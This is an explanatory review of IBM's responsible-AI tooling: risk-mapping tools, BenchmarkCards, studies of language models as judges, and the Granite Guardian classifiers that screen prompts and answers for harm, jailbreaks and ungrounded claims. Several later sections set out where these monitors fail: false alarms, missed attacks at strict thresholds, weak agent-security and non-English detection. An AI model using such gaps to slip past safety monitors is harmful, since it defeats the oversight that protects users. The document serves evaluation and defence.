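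A user can at least open these sources and see the problem. When the team checked 75 citations from GPT-OSS-120B, only 18.7% had the correct author, year, venue and link. LITMUS does not estimate how likely or severe a risk is, and it tends to miss undocumented risks. Expert review is also an imperfect check, because when three experts reviewed 50 of its records, any two agreed only 72% of the time on average.

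### BenchmarkCards

After choosing the risks, a team needs tests that measure them. Information about a benchmark is often spread across a paper, a code repository and a web page, and benchmarks that sound similar can measure different things. For example, BBQ tests whether a model falls back on social stereotypes when it answers questions, while RealToxicityPrompts tests whether it continues text with toxic language. A company worried about abusive replies could get a good score on BBQ and learn almost nothing about whether its model produces them.

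Sokol, Daly and colleagues (2024), in *BenchmarkCards*, proposed a standard description with six groups of fields:

- **Benchmark details:** name, overview, subject areas, languages and similar benchmarks.
- **Purpose and users:** goal, audience, tasks, limitations and unsuitable uses.
- **Data:** source, size, format and how people or software labelled it.
- **Methodology:** metrics, calculations, how to interpret a score, earlier results and quality checks.
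- **Targeted risks:** the matching Atlas risks, affected groups and possible harm.
- **Ethical and legal considerations:** privacy, licence, consent and compliance with regulations.

The team had GPT-4o mini draft 100 cards from published papers, then interviewed ten benchmark users, eight of them PhD students or postdoctoral researchers. The interviewees generally liked the format, and more than half asked for sample questions and comparisons with similar benchmarks. They expected the cards to help them choose benchmarks, but the study did not test this by having them choose with and without a card.

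The team also received responses from 25 benchmark authors, ten of whom said that everything was correct or needed only minor clarification. Sokol and colleagues take the responses as broad confirmation that the cards were accurate, but this is a generous reading because the other 15 gave neither answer. The benchmark authors' corrections covered dataset sizes, methods and risks that did not seem to apply.

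The Advisor is also limited to tests that already exist, so better descriptions of a use cannot make up for missing tests. When the team matched more than 130 benchmarks to risk taxonomies, it found many for bias and few for risks such as the effect of AI on jobs.

Hofmann, Vejsbjerg and colleagues, including Daly, automated more of the process in *Auto-BenchmarkCard* (2025). Their software collects information from a benchmark's catalogue entry, online repository and paper. A language model drafts the card, and Risk Atlas Nexus adds possible risks. The software then splits the card into single statements, and FactReasoner scores each from 0 (contradicted by the sources) to 1 (supported). A language model or a person then corrects low-scoring statements.

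This should catch invented facts, but it does not catch omissions. If a benchmark is mainly in English and Spanish with a little Portuguese, a card that lists only Portuguese would pass. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give no accuracy figures for the finished cards.

### How reliable are language models as judges?

The Advisor uses a language model to connect answers to risks and rate their severity, so the quality of its advice depends on those judgments. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as judges and collected about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, where the judge picks the better of two answers, the models agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 34 to 41 points lower. Part of that gap probably arises because the raw figures leave out cases that people had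 marked as ties, but a figure like 85% still overstates how good a judge is.

Norman and colleagues also found that two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, gave very consistent verdicts but favoured answers because of their position. Swapping the order of the answers would reveal this bias, but rerunning the judge on the same order would not. Performance on one task also did not reliably predict performance on another. For example, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but 20th on a benchmark with objectively correct answers.

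Judges can do much better when the question is narrow. Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, tested AI assistants on 110 questions about the EU AI Act. A language model marked each answer against a short list of required points, and a human reviewer agreed with all 50 of the marking decisions they checked. This is good evidence that a model can apply clear criteria, though somebody still has to write good criteria. On one question, 45 of 48 answers failed because the criterion required a clear "no" and rejected "not necessarily". Virgolin and colleagues accept that this may partly reflect the question writer's preference.

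Rating a risk as high or medium takes more judgment, so *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) is a closer comparison. Ten models rated 120 fictional technical documents for compliance with the EU AI Act, on a scale from 1 to 5. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was within one point of the legal experts' median on all but seven documents. The weakest, o3 mini, rated compliance higher than the experts did in 54.2% of cases and lower in only 1.7%. A company that relied on it would tend to approve systems that lawyers would question. The experts agreed with one another only moderately, so some of the difference between models and experts reflects legal uncertainty.

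Small models need particular caution. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) tested four of them on yes-or-no compliance questions about 49 cases, and average agreement with the expected answers ranged from 51.5% to 69.1%. Reordering the questions lowered agreement on some criteria by as much as 25 points. The sample is small, but the largest model tested had 7 billion parameters, close to the 8 billion of the model that filled in the Advisor's questionnaire.

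These results support using a capable, current model for specific checks and testing it on the company's own cases. They give much less support for relying on a single severity rating from a general prompt like the Advisor's.

### Does responsible AI slow development?

In a March 2026 ELLIS profile, Daly says that responsible AI "doesn't have to be an optional compliance burden that slows development", and that it can help engineers work quickly while protecting people from harm. In a June 2025 seminar for Politecnico di Torino, she called for a "governance-first ecosystem" in which developers turn risks into concrete tests and safeguards. The tools she named included Risk Atlas Nexus, BenchmarkCards and FactReasoner.

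According to AI Ireland's *Responsible AI in Practice*, a written summary of a January 2026 podcast interview, Daly wants companies to turn static governance documents into tools that fit into developers' normal work, and to combine automation with human-curated knowledge. She advises them to start small and use existing guardrails.

Marino and colleagues cite estimates that a compliance assessment can take up to two and a half days and cost €7,500 for each AI system. Checking a form that the Advisor has completed should usually be quicker than filling in a blank one, and a stored report could save a team from repeating the work. But Daly and colleagues did not measure how long people took to use the Advisor or correct its answers. A fifth of its yes-or-no answers were wrong, so users would need to check them carefully, which would use up some of the time saved.

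*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) reports on ten workshops that tested this kind of help. 54 people, in teams with and without AI assistance, discussed the possible effects of an AI system. The assistance improved the assessments for a chatbot companion, but brought limited improvement for a system that allocates donor kidneys. Govers and colleagues suggest that current AI may be less useful where deep expertise matters.

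The triage chatbot has something in common with both cases, but its most serious risks are medical. A model can probably fill in much of the form and suggest the common risks, which supports Daly's argument as far as paperwork is concerned. But a hospital would still need clinicians to spend time working out which symptoms the chatbot might misjudge.

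## Granite Guardian: models that detect risky prompts and answers

A hospital that has decided what its chatbot must not tell patients still needs to check each answer before a patient reads it. IBM's first approach was a library of small classifiers, each of which detects one kind of harm. *Detectors for Safe and Reliable LLMs* (Achintalwar, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes how IBM built the library. Daly is one of the paper's 38 authors, who are listed alphabetically.

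### Why IBM built small detectors

A company often cannot make a language model safer by retraining it. Training may cost too much, or the supplier may let customers send prompts to the model but not change it. Companies that can adapt a model risk weakening its existing safeguards. A separate detector avoids these problems because it works alongside any model.

Small detectors also need less computing power. IBM's had about 30 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while a large language model has billions. The team used an automated search to find a design that kept 95% of the accuracy of a standard small language model and ran seven times faster on an ordinary processor. Because the researchers trained each detector themselves, they knew exactly what data it had been trained on.

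The library had detectors for open and subtler hatred, stigma, claims that a source does not support, and dangerous advice that sounds harmless. IBM used the open-hatred detector to filter training data for its Granite language models. It also ran several detectors on model output in an internal laboratory with more than 25,000 users.

That trial exposed some weaknesses. Users found that the detector for subtle hatred flagged a lot of innocent text. Achintalwar and colleagues attribute such errors to the detectors' overconfidence. They had trained many detectors on a single style of writing, such as headlines or social media posts, and the detectors remained confident when the style changed. The detectors also did badly on evasive answers, and on long ones because most of the training examples were short.

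One remedy was to let a detector abstain. The team used conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns both labels, "hate" and "not hate", when a text is consistent with either. When the detector abstained on those texts, its F1 score on the rest rose by 3%. This score excludes the hardest cases, which someone still has to decide.

### One model for many risks

Granite Guardian replaces the separate classifiers with a single language model that reads a definition of the risk along with the text. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) introduced versions with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. Daly is eighteenth of the 23 authors. The team drew on the AI Risk Atlas to choose and define the risks.

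The models check both prompts and answers for social bias, profanity, sexual content, unethical behaviour and violence. A general "harm" category covers anything else widely considered harmful. The models also check prompts for jailbreaking, which is an attempt to get round a model's safeguards.

Three more risks concern retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a set of documents and a language model writes an answer from what it finds:

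- **Context relevance:** the documents do not help to answer the question.
- **Groundedness:** the answer contains claims that the documents contradict or do not support.
- **Answer relevance:** the answer does not address the question.

IBM illustrates groundedness with a document about Andy Warhol's film *Eat*. It gives the date Jonas Mekas first showed the film, July 16, 1964, and his date of birth, December 24, 1922. An answer that Mekas first showed the film on December 24, 1922 is ungrounded, although that date appears in the document. A search for matching words would miss this mistake. A groundedness check doesn't catch errors in the documents themselves. If the hospital's documents give an outdated dose and the chatbot repeats it, the answer is grounded but dangerous.

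### The training data

The team began with prompts from a public collection that Anthropic had assembled to train harmless models. Three language models wrote new answers, giving 7,000 prompt-answer pairs. Three people independently labelled the prompt and the answer in each pair as safe or unsafe and chose a category. Their agreement on prompts was between 0.82 and 0.89 for most categories but only 0.725 for jailbreaking, which even people found harder to recognise.

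For the next round, a partly trained Granite Guardian scored 11,000 new examples, and the team selected 1,000 on which it was uncertain, on the idea that a person's label improves a model most where the model is close to guessing. The model had classified only 409 of the answers as unsafe, and the team took 400 of those, so uncertainty mattered mainly in the choice of the 600 "safe" examples.

All 18 labellers in the published list lived in the United States, eight of them in Florida. They varied in age, education and ethnicity, and Padhi and colleagues describe them as diverse. But judgments about profanity or bias vary between countries, so a company outside the United States should check whether it agrees with the labellers' judgments.

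Language models wrote the rest of the new training data. Some of the prompts are harmful, while others sound alarming but are harmless, such as a question about how to smash a ball in tennis. People labelled about 2,000 of the resulting pairs. To decide which kinds of attack to cover, the team drew on *Attack Atlas* (2024), a paper by Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues, including Daly, on the pitfalls of red teaming (testing a system by attacking it).

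For the RAG risks, a language model took questions and documents from public datasets and wrote deliberate failures. In one example, the document describes an American singer who has lived in Britain for more than 30 years, and the question is about her nationality. The wrong answer is "British", which is useful because a careless reader might well give it.

### From a definition to a probability

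Granite Guardian's input follows a fixed template that contains an instruction to act as a safety agent, the text to check, the definition of one risk and the question of whether the text meets that definition. The model must answer Yes or No. A developer can check for a different risk by changing the definition, without changing the model. Developers can also write their own definitions, though IBM warns that these need testing.

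A bare Yes or No hides how close the decision was. A language model chooses its next word, or piece of a word, from a list of candidates with probabilities, so Granite Guardian uses those to calculate a score. It takes the 20 most likely candidates, adds up the probabilities of all the forms of "Yes", does the same for "No", and calculates:

probability of risk = Yes total ÷ (Yes total + No total)

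As an invented example, suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.40, "yes" 0.20, "No" 0.28 and "no" 0.02, with the remaining 0.10 spread over unrelated words. The Yes total is 0.60 and the No total is 0.30, so the probability of risk is 0.60 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.67. Using only the capitalised forms would give about 0.59.

The hospital then chooses a threshold. At 0.5 the system would flag this message, and at 0.8 it would let the message through. A score of 0.67 does not mean that two-thirds of such messages are harmful. Padhi and colleagues measured how well the scores separate harmful from harmless text, not how closely they match the proportion of messages that are harmful. The earlier detectors were overconfident, which is a good reason to check both.

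### The first results

The main measure in the 2024 evaluation was AUC, the area under the ROC curve. The curve plots the share of harmful messages a detector catches against the share of harmless messages it flags as the threshold changes. AUC is also the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen harmful message a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

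The team combined several public datasets of harmful and harmless text, and compared Granite Guardian with Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma. Recall here counts harmful items caught, and precision counts correct flags:

| Model | AUC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.871 | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Llama Guard 2 8B | 0.841 | 0.627 | 0.852 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.826 | 0.607 | 0.857 |
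| Llama Guard 7B | 0.824 | 0.533 | 0.861 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.796 | 0.575 | 0.765 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.782 | 0.747 | 0.614 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.772 | 0.295 | 0.849 |

The 8B model had the highest AUC. The 2B model scored lower than every Llama Guard model, including one with half as many parameters. It achieved the highest recall of any model by flagging so much that almost four in ten of its flags were wrong.

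The comparison favoured IBM in two ways. The team ran ShieldGemma with only its policy on dangerous content, although the test items also included hate, harassment and sexual material, which partly explains its low recall. Three of the test sets, AegisSafetyTest, BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, also take at least some of their prompts from the same Anthropic collection as Granite Guardian's training data, and together they supply nearly half the test items. Even if no prompt appeared in both training and testing, these test prompts would have been similar in style to the training prompts.

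The 8B model had the highest F1 score on all three of those sets and on ToxicChat, a set of real users' messages to a chatbot. It scored 0.745 on OpenAI's moderation data, compared with 0.792 for Llama Guard 3 8B. On a set of answers to prompts that sound harmful but may not be, it scored 0.849, compared with 0.908 for Llama Guard 2. It led overall on this mix of tests, but a different mix could have put a Llama Guard model first.

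### What false alarms do in practice

About 41% of the test items were harmful. The share is much lower in most chatbots, so far fewer of the detector's flags would be correct. In the test, the 8B model caught 68% of harmful items at a false-alarm rate of about 10%. If a chatbot received 10,000 messages and 100 were harmful, a detector with those rates would catch 68 of the harmful messages and wrongly flag about 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only about 6% of its flags would be correct.

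Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms, but it also lets more harmful messages through. Padhi and colleagues report detection at two stricter settings, which would give these results for the same 10,000 messages:

| False-alarm rate | Harmful messages caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68 | 990 | 6% |
| 1% | 29 | 99 | 23% |
| 0.1% | 7 | 10 | About 40% |

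Which row is best depends on how the hospital uses the flags. If it blocks every flagged message, 990 patients with reasonable questions get no answer under the first setting, and 71 harmful messages get through under the second. If staff review the flagged messages instead, the first setting looks much better, because they read 1,058 messages instead of 10,000 and find two-thirds of the harmful ones. IBM recommends its main Guardian models for risk assessment, monitoring and spot checks, partly because of their cost and speed. For faster filtering of hateful or profane text, it offers a separate model with 38 million parameters, about the size of the original detectors.

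The 8B model's advantage also depends on the false-alarm rate. At a 1% rate, Llama Guard 3 8B caught 32% of harmful items and Granite Guardian caught 29%. On these figures, a company that can tolerate few false alarms would have had no reason to prefer IBM's model, despite its higher AUC.

### Groundedness results

Padhi and colleagues tested groundedness detection on nine datasets from TRUE, a benchmark of texts that people have marked as consistent or inconsistent with a source. The 8B model's average AUC was 0.854, second to 0.873 for a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, a model built solely to check facts against a source. This is a good result for a general detector, but WeCheck, another specialist, scored 0.850 with 0.4 billion parameters. A company that needed only a groundedness check could therefore have got almost the same performance from a model one-twentieth the size.

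The scores behind this average vary widely. Granite Guardian scored 0.946 on claims from conversations, which people had paired with evidence from Wikipedia, but 0.719 on a set of news summaries. TRUE consists of summaries, dialogue and paraphrases, so it only indirectly tests groundedness for a chatbot that searches a hospital's own guidelines. Padhi and colleagues give no benchmark results for context relevance or answer relevance.

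### Granite Guardian 4.1

The latest version is Granite Guardian 4.1, which has 8 billion parameters. IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models* describes it as a direct replacement for version 3.3, with additional risk definitions. Ollama, which distributes models for people to run on their own computers, lists the release date as April 2026 on its *Granite Guardian 4.1* page and compares the two versions' scores.

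By version 3.3, Granite Guardian could check an AI agent's use of tools. In IBM's example, a user asks for comments on a video. The tool expects the video's number under one field name, but the agent supplies it under another, so Granite Guardian flags the call. Version 3.3 could also write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. This "thinking" mode lets a reviewer check the reasoning, but it raised version 4.1's score on a groundedness benchmark only from 0.760 to 0.764.

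Version 4.1 improves most at applying rules that users write themselves, such as "all lines must start with a capital letter". On a test of several such rules at once, balanced accuracy rose from 0.458 in version 3.3 to 0.844. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on cases where the right answer is yes and cases where it is no, so guessing scores 0.5, slightly better than version 3.3. The score for detecting faulty tool calls rose from 0.74 to 0.79.

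Harm detection did not improve. With the model's thinking mode off, the F1 score on unfamiliar safety data fell from 0.81 to 0.79. The drop is small, but a company that uses the model only as a safety filter should test 4.1 on its own messages before upgrading.

### Tests by other groups

The most favourable outside evidence comes from GuardBench, a benchmark by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. According to IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, Granite Guardian models held six of the top ten places on the GuardBench leaderboard in 2025, including the first three. Several of those six are successive versions of the same model, but the result shows that Granite Guardian's early lead did not depend only on IBM's own choice of tests.

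*Poly-Guard* (2025) introduced a harder kind of test, with data based on actual policies and regulations. On its EU AI Act data, which has 27 categories, the 3-billion-parameter Granite Guardian had an average F1 of 0.679, the 5-billion-parameter version 0.633, and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail 0.283. The larger Granite Guardian's scores ranged from 0.814 in its best category to 0.288 in its worst, so a company could learn very little from the average about the one rule it most needs to enforce.

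Makers of competing detectors published two further comparisons in July 2026. *Semalith v1.4* (2026) reports that Granite Guardian 3.3 did better than a version of the much smaller Semalith on benchmarks of plainly harmful requests. But Granite Guardian also flagged 54.9% of 532 BeaverTails items labeled "safe", and Semalith flagged 47.4% of them. Because two unrelated detectors each flagged about half the items, some of the labels may be wrong, or the items may be unusually borderline. The 54.9% figure is a reason for concern about false alarms, but it is a poor estimate of how often they would occur in ordinary use.

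The other comparison is in *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a paper from the Chinese company Ant Group that covers security threats to AI agents, such as attempts to steal confidential data or misuse tools, in 133 languages. Ant Group's own models did best, which is unsurprising because the company used similar methods to make their training data and its two main benchmarks. The comparison between two versions of Granite Guardian is more informative, since neither had that advantage.

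Version 3.2 caught 79% of the risky requests in a set of 63,431 user requests, while version 4.1 caught 61%. The precision figures imply that false alarms fell from about 17% of harmless requests to 1.5%. Which version is better for screening requests therefore depends on how much harm a missed attack would do. Version 4.1 was clearly better overall on agents' responses, where F1 rose from 82.0 to 91.3, although recall fell from 95% to 87%.

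Ant Group also adapted 3,435 requests from five public benchmarks made by other researchers. Version 4.1 caught 68% of the risky requests and, judging by its precision, flagged about 38% of the harmless ones. Agent security differs from the hateful or violent content that Granite Guardian was originally meant to catch, so a good score on ordinary harm benchmarks is weak evidence of how well it detects agent security risks.

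Language may explain part of the weak performance. IBM trained and tested Granite Guardian only on English, but Ant Group's test also covers other languages. The overall scores combine the effects of unfamiliar languages and unfamiliar threats, so they cannot show how much each contributed.

A detector's performance can depend heavily on the language. In *OpenGuardrails* (2025), WildGuard, another detector for English, had an F1 score of 74.5 on English answers but only 44.4 on Arabic ones. Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages, and the stricter setting of its 4-billion-parameter version scored 79.3 in English and 78.6 in Arabic. Granite Guardian might do better in Arabic than WildGuard, but a hospital with Arabic-speaking patients would need to test it on Arabic messages or choose a detector trained for the language.
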